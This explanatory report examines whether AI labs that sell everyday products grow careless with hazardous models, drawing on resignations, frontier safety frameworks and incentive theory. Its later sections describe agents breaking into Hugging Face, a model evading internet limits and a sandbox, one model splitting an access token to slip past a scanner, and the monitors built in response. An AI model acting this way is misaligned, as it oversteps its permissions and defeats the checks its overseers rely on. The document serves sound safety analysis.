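# Does safety culture erode for hazardous models in AI labs that also sell ordinary products?

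## What a mixed AI lab is and what safety culture means

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models also sell everyday software that runs on them. One of these companies is OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety document for an October update to two of its models, covers how the models answer users under eighteen, handle questions about health, and perform on cases that users had flagged. Four weeks later, on 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top hazard level in its safety policy, and lets only a small group of vetted customers use it. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel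 of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. OpenAI also has a new picture-editing tool, ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Business Today's report on the GPT-6 Cyber release, *An AI model that can hack*, includes a recommendation for an article about it.

Staff who work on picture editors and chatbots learn that a mistake usually leads only to a complaint and a patch. Critics of mixed labs fear that this experience makes people careless about models whose misuse could cut off a city's power. Defenders think that working on ordinary products makes the work on hazardous models safer.

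### Two lines of work under one roof

A company of this kind is a *mixed-hazard organisation*, meaning it runs at least one programme that could cause very grave harm alongside others that could not. Air forces, public health agencies, oil companies and drug makers have been organised this way for decades, and they have produced more accident reports than AI labs have.

In an AI lab, the *hazardous line* consists of the models at or near a level of ability that the lab itself considers dangerous. The *lower-hazard line* consists of its ordinary models and products. The two lines are harder to separate than those in a factory, because a lab can sell one underlying model in two versions. Anthropic, for example, sells Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 with stricter safeguards to the general public. Customers pay for the hazardous models too, so the border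 does not separate work that earns money from work that doesn't. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the same standard price for both versions.

*Spillover* is the passage of habits, staff, money, attention or standards from one line to the other. It can be harmful. For example, an engineer who learned on a chatbot that problems can always be fixed after launch might test a cyber model with the same attitude. Spillover can also help, as when a misuse detector that a team built for the chatbot later catches an attacker on the cyber model. A *separation rule* is any rule meant to control spillover by keeping the hazardous line apart, whether in staff, buildings, equipment, budget, command or release decisions. A lab could, for example, bar anyone with a sales target from voting on the release of a hazardous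 model and leave everything else shared.

### Safety culture, safety climate and drift

The term "safety culture" comes from the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it that year in its report on the accident. In 1991 the group published a fuller definition, based on whether an organisation and its people give safety the attention it deserves, ahead of everything else. This report uses *safety culture* to mean the shared habits and priorities that decide how people treat hazards when nobody is checking.

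That definition makes safety culture hard to observe, because an inspector's visit is itself a check. Researchers mostly measure *safety climate* instead, which is what employees say in surveys about how much safety really counts where they work. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980 with a questionnaire for workers in Israeli industry. Climate surveys are cheap and repeatable, but they record perceptions, and workers who have grown used to a bad practice may sincerely report that all is well. No outsider has run such a survey at the AI labs year after year, so evidence of how their culture has changed must come from accidents, resignations and the labs' own documents.

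The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which departures from a rule come to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger. The designers of the shuttle's booster rockets expected no erosion of the O-rings that sealed the joints, but shuttles kept returning safely with eroded rings, so NASA's managers came to see the erosion as tolerable. The rings failed on a freezing morning in January 1986, and seven people died.

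*Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by a former spacecraft test engineer, draws on the findings of the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions. Feynman also wrote that officials altered the safety criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they could certify flights in time to keep to the launch schedule.

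Safety culture can erode around a hazardous technology without bad habits spreading from a safer product, as it did before the Challenger disaster. The pressure to launch came from within the shuttle programme, whose managers wanted a rapid schedule to justify the money already spent on it. Evidence that safety culture has eroded at an AI lab therefore does not by itself show that selling chatbots was the cause.

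### How the labs grade hazard

Each of the large labs publishes a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that sets *capability thresholds* and commits the lab to stronger safeguards for a model that reaches them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, so it concerns what a model can do, not what it will agree to do. For example, in an internal test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for things like chained exploits, while the standard GPT-5.6, with its guardrails on, completed 1.5%. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI nonetheless put GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same level as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it is built on.

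OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework and first published it in December 2023. Its newest safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), sorts dangerous abilities into three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework has two levels. Its 2025 edition rates a model High if it could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

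Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarizes the Critical level for cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra would reach this level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

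Anthropic has a separate scale for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapons for people with modest technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. Another set of thresholds covers autonomy, including the point at which models greatly speed up AI research.

To judge whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic had teams use the model to work on demanding scientific scenarios, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but complains that Anthropic never says what score would have changed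 the decision.

The grades that the two labs had given their recent models by 10 November 2026 were these:

| Lab | Model | The lab's own grade | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity, below Critical | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High in cybersecurity, below Critical | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI |
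| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | CNA |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Below CB-2; below the AI research threshold; risk from misalignment "low" | thezvi |

Misalignment, in the last row, means that a model pursues ends its makers did not intend.

These grades are the best public guide to which models belong to the hazardous line, but the labs grade their own models, and outsiders sometimes disagree. On the AI research threshold, thezvi rejects Anthropic's finding outright. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns a newer model that Anthropic had not released, so it does not settle the grade of Mythos 5.2, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

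The labs can also move the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons since the previous edition. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework the same month, after Astra had come near the Critical line. A lab may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because the old one had become inconvenient. Feynman's remark about logical-sounding arguments is a reason to read the revisions closely, but it is not proof of bad faith.

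METR's estimate raises another complication, which is that much of the hazard comes from *internal deployment*, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, whether or not the lab releases it. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that the kinds of misalignment it knows about or considers most probable are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use. If so, a lab that took care only with releases would leave the larger of these two risks unaddressed.

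### How large the ordinary business is

Anthropic's accounts give an idea of the size of the commercial interests weighed against safety. On 2 November, the company filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives revenue figures from the filing of $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited, since interim accounts in such filings ordinarily are.

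Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year before. They included over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees for all its work, including serving these customers and safety.

Anthropic's obligations are larger still. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which it must fund from sales or from investors. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second. Safeguards use the same computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. These figures show how expensive a delay has become, though not that anyone has skimped on safety. Anthropic warns investors in its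 prospectus that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about mixed labs usually contain three claims, and each could be true while the next was false.

1. Rigour on the hazardous line has fallen.
2. It fell because of the product line.
3. Separating the two lines would have prevented the fall.

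OpenAI developed its models through *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing models step by step and improving the safeguards from what it learns in use. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports before he resigned, said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this worked well for chatbots, but that models able to act in the world need far more rigour than was necessary even a few months earlier. His complaint is that OpenAI has not kept up with the rising need for rigour, which could be true even if the company is more careful than it was in 2023. Counting its new safeguards would therefore not refute him. Anthropic, by contrast, has postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its protections, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports.

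Robinson leans towards blaming the product line, since the habits he describes come from the chatbot years. In his essay for *The Atlantic*, which Engadget quotes in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he also describes a company that "springs from one launch to the next". But a lab with no chatbot could also hurry, because of rivalry with other labs or its founders' ambition. Comparing mixed labs with labs that build only hazardous models would help separate these causes, though hardly any of the latter exist.

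This report therefore relies on evidence from other industries, though the comparison has limits. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found a standing objection to them, which is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. She answers that a precedent can still supply concepts and warnings even when its policies can't be copied. That seems right for the first two claims, which concern how people behave in organisations, but less certain for the third. A lab whose dangerous model is also its popular product can't separate the two in quite the way an air force can keep its bombers and missiles at different bases.

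Robinson asks for systems that tolerate human error, not for separation. His examples are airports and nuclear power stations, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without bringing down an aircraft because somebody planned for the error. A mixed lab could build in that kind of redundancy. A lab that separated its hazardous models from its ordinary products could still fail to do so, and could leave the hazardous side with fewer skilled people and less news of what goes wrong elsewhere in the company.

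There are three competing views on these claims. The first is that ordinary products weaken care for hazardous models, because the deadlines, habits and rewards of the larger business spread to the smaller, more dangerous one. The second is that a shared organisation strengthens safety, because the everyday business supplies money, staff and, most importantly, experience of real use, which teaches the lab how to protect its hazardous models. The third is that authority and rules matter more than the product mix, and that labs should be checked for an *independent safety authority*, a body inside or outside the organisation that can stop work and does not answer to those responsible for output.

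## The view that ordinary products weaken care for hazardous models

On this view, a mixed lab grows careless with its dangerous models because its staff spend most of their working time on products where carelessness does little harm. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, made the most widely reported recent case for a similar view in his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Robinson spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

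### Robinson's argument and OpenAI's reply

In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson writes that the people who run AI companies succeeded through "extreme confidence" and that the humility dangerous technology demands does not come naturally to them. Confident people assume that they can solve problems as they come up. Iterative deployment then looks sensible, because they see little to lose in releasing a model and fixing whatever breaks.

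Robinson argues that a company that works this way will fail every so often, and that its failures will grow as its models become more capable. If each launch carried a 5% chance of a serious failure, to use an invented figure, a company that made 12 launches would have a 46% chance of at least one. Those odds may be tolerable for a chatbot, but hardly anyone would accept them for a model that could hold a hospital's computers for ransom, which is one of Robinson's examples. If a model permanently escaped human control, nobody would be able to patch it.

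Robinson quotes Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, on that last danger. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the essay, Christiano saw a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson concludes that labs can no longer rely on learning from their mistakes. The title of Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) comes from that part of the essay.

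His main examples are from summer and early autumn 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI tightened its security, but a model in training later got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, which it should also have done.

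Both incidents involved models that OpenAI had not released, so neither was a case of launching first and patching later. A supporter of this view therefore has to argue that the habit of fixing things afterwards spread from ordinary products into research. That is plausible, and Robinson, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, calls such incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate", though that speed could have causes other than selling products.

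Robinson wants labs to rely more on people who already know how to run dangerous operations. He also wants them to develop new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is looking, and to do so before building anything much more capable. He says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in finance, a claim an outsider could test by checking staff CVs. The claim also suggests that the ordinary business could affect the hazardous one through hiring, because a company that mostly makes software will mostly hire people with software experience.

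He does not expect the labs to change by themselves, and thinks that stronger incentives for safety must come from outside. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* also quotes him as saying that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". These positions are a little in tension, since outside pressure usually comes as a law or a rule. Perhaps he means that a law can penalize failures, but preventing them depends on the staff's habits.

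OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and secure. He said OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also said it was improving security in its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and strengthening its real-time monitoring.

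On 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that the model had done poorly on tests for misalignment and had shown more deception. The cancellation counts against the strongest version of Robinson's complaint, because a company that cared only about launches would not have cancelled one. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, since OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. Robinson was also asking for enough redundancy that one failed alarm would not matter, whereas Pusateri's list consists largely of better ways to watch and contain models that misbehave.

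Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, doubted Robinson's motives. Some complained that people denounce AI companies only after their share options have vested, and others suspected a publicity stunt ahead of a share sale. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm but said that he alone decided to speak. These doubts are irrelevant to whether OpenAI employs anyone from the nuclear industry. A more serious problem is that resignation essays come from people unhappy enough to leave, while colleagues who think the company is careful enough have less reason to write to a magazine.

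Other insiders besides Robinson have complained. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, made a similar charge when he resigned. Tech Brew (2026) covered two departures in one week of February 2026. Sharma, a safety lead at Anthropic, said he had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left because ChatGPT was about to carry advertisements. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's responses, but Hitzig feared that the company was "building an economic engine" that would push it to break these promises. Her worry concerned the privacy and trust of ordinary users, so it is evidence about commercial pressure in general but offers little evidence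 about hazardous models.

Current and former staff have also told Reuters that builders are celebrated more than those who urge caution. This bears more directly on safety culture, because what colleagues admire is a large part of any culture. But it does not show whose view prevails in decisions, since cautious staff may have the power to stop a launch even if they are unpopular.

### How the larger business draws attention, careers and procedures

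The insiders say more about the mood than about how ordinary products would weaken care. The view is true only if these products change how people work with hazardous models, and its supporters can point to several ways this might happen.

The simplest argument for this view is that ordinary products take up leaders' time. Thousands of large customers send a steady stream of complaints, renewals and requests, each with a deadline. A weakness in a hazardous model's safeguards creates no such demands until somebody exploits it. Leaders who deal with whatever is most pressing will therefore spend their days on the larger business without deciding that it matters more. Critics of the US Air Force similarly say that its bomber force's conventional missions crowded out its nuclear ones. Robinson's account of his decision to leave OpenAI fits this pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety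 employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change of outlook, but that the pace inside the company made this next to impossible.

Ambitious engineers may move to the projects that get leaders' attention, because those projects lead to promotion. If a successful product launch earns an engineer recognition while a year of preventing accidents produces no visible result, the most able engineers will gradually move away from prevention, and those who remain will have less standing when they object to a deadline.

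This argument is harder to apply to AI labs, because their most hazardous models are usually also the most capable and the most admired. An engineer who wants prestige may well ask to work on a model like GPT-6 Cyber rather than on a picture editor. In that case, the work of guarding the model suffers because building it carries more prestige. A lab that made only hazardous models would have the same problem. The ordinary business makes it worse only if it adds to the rewards for building, for example by selling each new ability as a product and tracking its sales.

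Dismissals could also make staff think that safety work puts their careers at risk. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, replied that outsiders could not judge such a drastic step without knowing what kind of information it was. Nobody has published that detail, so the case does not yet support either side. But colleagues who suspect that the three lost their jobs for urging caution may keep quiet about their own concerns, even if that suspicion is wrong.

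Procedures can weaken even when nobody is ambitious or afraid. A lab might ship 50 model updates a year, 48 of them ordinary, and spend a day before each release searching for ways the model could break out of its test environment. If the search has never found anything in an ordinary model, a sensible manager might make it optional to save those 48 days a year. The two hazardous updates would then get the search only if somebody remembered to request it.

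The manager in this example improved the procedure for 96% of the cases it covers. The mechanism is hard to stop because each simplification looks good on the figures the lab collects. A small error can matter a great deal in such a system. 爱范儿 notes that Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error switched off some of its protections, though nothing in that account connects the error with ordinary products. Simplification can also help, because staff who face a long checklist of mostly pointless steps learn to tick boxes without looking, and they may take a short one more seriously.

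### What staff learn from a clean record

People also learn what is safe from what usually happens to them. If mistakes do little harm in most of their work, they may come to trust a shortcut that is dangerous in the rest of it.

Some invented numbers make this precise. Let the shortcut be skipping a final check on the network settings before testing a model. In ordinary work the shortcut causes a visible warning failure, such as a model reaching a website it should not have reached, once in 10,000 jobs. In hazardous work, where the models are better at finding a way out, it causes one in every 200 jobs. A mixed team takes the shortcut on 950 ordinary jobs and 50 hazardous ones. The chance that it sees no failure at all is

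0.9999⁹⁵⁰ × 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.909 × 0.778 ≈ 0.71.

So the mixed team has about a 71% chance of finishing its thousand jobs without a warning. For a team that takes the shortcut on 1,000 hazardous jobs, the chance is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. That team should expect around five warnings and will almost certainly give up the shortcut. In a lab with ten mixed teams, about seven would have no warnings, and their members would sincerely tell the other three teams that their warnings were bad luck.

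A clean record would mislead even a mixed team that took statistics seriously. Under a common rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean jobs, the team would be confident that the rate was below 0.3%, although the true rate on the hazardous jobs is 0.5%. The mistake is to pool ordinary and hazardous work. If the team had counted only its 50 hazardous jobs, the ceiling would have been 6%, and the team would have known that it had learned almost nothing about whether the shortcut was safe.

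The comparison between the two teams makes the view look stronger than it is in one respect, because the second team has done twenty times as much hazardous work as the first. If the mixed team did only its 50 hazardous jobs and none of its 950 ordinary ones, its chance of seeing no failure would be 78%, slightly higher than before. The ordinary jobs added a few warnings rather than hiding any, and they also added many successes that made the team feel experienced.

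If a lab does 50 hazardous jobs and 950 ordinary ones a year, moving the hazardous work into a separate team would remove the false comfort that staff take from the ordinary jobs. It would not by itself give the team more warnings to learn from, since the lab would still do only 50 hazardous jobs. Keeping separate records for hazardous jobs would remove much of the same false comfort at far less cost, provided that people looked at the records. A lab could also deliberately try the shortcut in a sealed environment until it had seen enough failures to know how often it fails.

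The example also assumes that failures in the two kinds of work look alike, that a warning comes before a disaster, and that people respond to warnings by dropping the shortcut. NASA's managers did not respond that way before the Challenger disaster, and even a thousand hazardous jobs would not protect a team that responded to warnings as they did.

### When the lab pays for what it can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, gives a more exact account of how one kind of work can drive out another. It considers employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores, so the teacher has a reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear expression, which the test doesn't measure.

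In a simplified version for an AI lab, an engineer divides her attention between product work and care for hazards. The first 10 units of attention are no burden to her, because she would rather be busy than bored. Beyond that she gets tired, and the burden is ½(*T* − 10)², where *T* is her total attention. The lab rewards her with 2 for each unit of product work, in bonuses or better prospects. It doesn't reward hazard care, because it can't tell how much she did.

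Whatever her total attention, she gains 2 for each unit she moves from hazard care to product work, and moving it makes her no more tired, so she gives all her attention to the product.

Each unit of product work brings in 2, while extra attention at a total of *T* costs her *T* − 10 per unit. She stops when the two are equal, at *T* = 12. She earns 24 and bears a cost of 2, which leaves her with 22. If she had spent 5 of her 12 units on hazard care, she would have been left with only 12.

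Even a bonus of 0.1 per unit reduces her hazard care to nothing, though it raises her total attention only to 10.1. With no bonus, she has no reason to prefer either task for the 10 units that are no burden to her, so she will divide them however the lab asks, such as 6 units of product work and 4 of hazard care. Compared with that split, the bonus of 2 doubles her product work to 12 units but eliminates all 4 units of care. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a flat salary even when they could measure part of the job.

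They also propose a remedy, which is to put the measured tasks in one job and the unmeasured tasks in another. The employer can then reward the first worker for results without drawing the second away from work that nobody can count. Two engineers with the same costs as before would produce the following:

| Arrangement | Units of product work | Units of hazard care |
|---|---|---|
| Both engineers do both tasks, with a bonus of 2 for product work | 24 | 0 |
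| Both do both tasks on a flat salary, and the lab asks for equal shares | 10 | 10 |
| One does product work with the bonus; the other does hazard care on a flat salary | 12 | 10 |

Splitting the jobs gives the lab as much hazard care as the flat salary and two more units of product work.

This remedy separates the people who produce from the people who take care. A lab could do that within every project while keeping its hazardous and ordinary models side by side. Suppose a lab instead moved its most dangerous model into its own division, but paid everyone there according to how well the model scored on tests of ability. Under the theory here, the division's care about hazards would still fall to zero, even though it had no ordinary products. The reasoning therefore supports having checkers without production targets more than it supports a separate hazardous laboratory.

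The split also works only if the second engineer is not rewarded for product sales. Many employees of AI companies hold shares or options, which rise in value when products sell. If hazard specialists can raise the value of their shares by helping a launch along, they still have some incentive to favor the product over care. A catastrophe would presumably wreck the share price, so employees who hold shares also have a reason to take care, but that reward is remote and each employee receives it whether or not she took care herself.

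The example depends on several assumptions, including that the engineer's two tasks compete for the same attention. If hazard care took up time that she could not use for the product anyway, or if product work made hazard care easier, the bonus would not reduce hazard care and might even increase it.

The argument also assumes that the lab can't measure care. Labs can count parts of it, such as the tests staff run or the weaknesses they report, and could pay for those. This helps to the extent that the counts track care, but otherwise staff will run many easy tests. In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, workers also dislike risk, so an employer who ties pay to an unreliable measure has to pay them extra for the uncertainty.

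The least realistic assumption is that the engineer does not care whether the model is safe, since many people join AI labs because they do. Suppose instead that each additional bit of hazard care gives her personal satisfaction, starting at 4 and falling steadily to zero by the fourth unit. Without a bonus, she does at least 4 units of hazard care. With a product bonus of 2, she does 2 units, because beyond that point more care would satisfy her less than the bonus. With a bonus of 3 she does 1 unit, and with a bonus of 4 she does none. Hazard care now falls gradually as the bonus rises instead of disappearing all at once, which seems closer to what people leaving the labs describe. A lab could therefore lose half its hazard care while employing people who sincerely value safety.

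Finally, the argument holds only if the engineer is free to choose how she spends her time. A rule that no model is released until a checker has signed off on certain tests would limit that freedom whatever her bonus, though she could still do the tests badly.

This argument is a deduction from assumptions about how people behave, so it cannot show that any lab has become less careful with hazardous models. Finding that out would require knowing how labs set bonuses and promotions for the people who work on those models, and outsiders can see little of that.

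### What evidence would count against the view

Once an accident has happened in a mixed organisation, a supporter of this view could almost always explain it as spillover. The view is testable only if its mechanisms predict some findings and rule out others.

| Mechanism | What investigators should find if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' attention | Care for hazards falls as the ordinary business grows | Care falls just as fast in organisations with no ordinary business |
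| Careers | Able staff avoid jobs guarding the hazardous line, and those jobs seldom lead to promotion | Such jobs attract able people and lead to the top |
| Simplified procedures | Staff caused accidents while following procedures that suited ordinary work | Staff caused accidents by ignoring procedures written for hazardous work |
| Learning from the common case | People who come from ordinary work take more shortcuts than hazardous-work specialists | Specialists of long standing take the same shortcuts |
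| Paying for measured output | Care is weakest where the same people answer for output and safety | Splitting the two jobs makes no difference |

The most important comparison is with programmes that do only hazardous work, because their leaders can also reward output and neglect care. If these programmes have the same kinds of accidents as mixed ones, and as many for the amount of hazardous work they do, the ordinary business is probably not the cause. Comparing totals would be misleading, because a programme that does twenty times as much hazardous work will have more accidents even if it is more careful.

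Another way to test this view in AI labs is to look at when care weakens. If ordinary products are the cause, a lab's care should weaken as its product revenue and customer numbers grow, and it should weaken first among people who work on both kinds of model. Rivalry between labs would instead weaken care when a competitor is about to release a stronger model, including at labs that sell very little. The two causes are hard to tell apart in 2026 because revenue and rivalry have grown together. It would be strong evidence against the view if a lab lost much of its ordinary business and kept rushing its hazardous models, or if a lab's sales kept rising while it repeatedly gave up launches to make those models safer.

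## The view that a shared organisation strengthens safety

People who defend mixed labs think that separating hazardous models from ordinary products would remove much of what keeps the hazardous models safe. They argue that wide use of weaker models exposes failures early, that sales pay for safeguards, that the strictest safeguards can spread to every model, and that a team that does only hazardous work gets out of practice and hears less criticism. The labs make the first argument openly. Pieces of the other three appear in policies the labs wrote for other purposes.

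### Finding failures while they are small

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) argues for iterative deployment. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, a lab would learn little from earlier models about how to handle AGI, and the best preparation would be to treat weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, a text generator that it at first held back for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with labs learning from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI argues that under these conditions "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

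The number of users matters because some failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding the fault, while a product that handles ten million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily. The lab can study those cases while the model is still too weak to do much harm. Customers also try things that testers wouldn't think of, and OpenAI has credited real-world use with making its policies against misuse more precise.

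Learning from earlier models' failures works only if somebody notices them and the next model fails in similar ways. OpenAI partly concedes that the next model may fail differently, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might test them in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users.

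In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi supports iterative deployment, with precautions, for the models of that time, and is more willing to accept it when a lab can still withdraw the model. But he doubts that progress is smooth, and counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among several plausible jumps in OpenAI's history. A future jump could bring an ability that both makes a model more dangerous and defeats existing safety methods. He thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a lab uses it partly to work out when to stop.

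Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the burden of proof in OpenAI's statement subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That matters most for irreversible failures, which are also the reason for Robinson's objection to learning by trial and error.

### What OpenAI learned from a model it had not released

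OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone on one task for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored what it did.

One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its entry.

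On another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the same problem, and it tried to get them from the grading system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password for programs. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which its program rejoined when it ran. The model was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

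OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed such behaviour. Many controls on AI assistants judge one action at a time, and here each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence did not. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session.

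OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it took effect. OpenAI gives no counts and judged the severity itself, so this is modest evidence that the repairs work. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that covers only the internal use of one model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month.

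OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and limited use exposed the problem while the company could still pause. This is a good reason to try a model on a small scale first, but a weak argument for running a chatbot business in the same lab. The failures came from the new model's persistence, and years of selling less persistent models had not revealed them. A lab with no products could have learned the same things by giving the model to a few employees.

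The mistake was not fully reversible, even at this small scale. OpenAI quickly closed the entry on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later record entries cited it. This was harmless because the method was only a training trick, but a working cyberattack could spread in the same way.

Defenders could reply that a company with many kinds of work gives a new model more varied tasks and therefore finds more of its faults. That may be true, though OpenAI doesn't report which staff noticed the problems or what their usual work was.

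Anthropic provides a better example of a lab applying lessons from a weaker model to a stronger one. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wanted to test new filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put the filters on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that it had judged to be well short of its weapons threshold, and offered rewards to outside researchers who could get round them. This and other testing revealed a small number of potentially effective tricks, and Anthropic found remedies for them before putting the filters on Opus 4. But the weaknesses were found by paid testers rather than customers, so a lab could repeat the exercise with a weaker model that it didn't sell.

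### Products as a source of money

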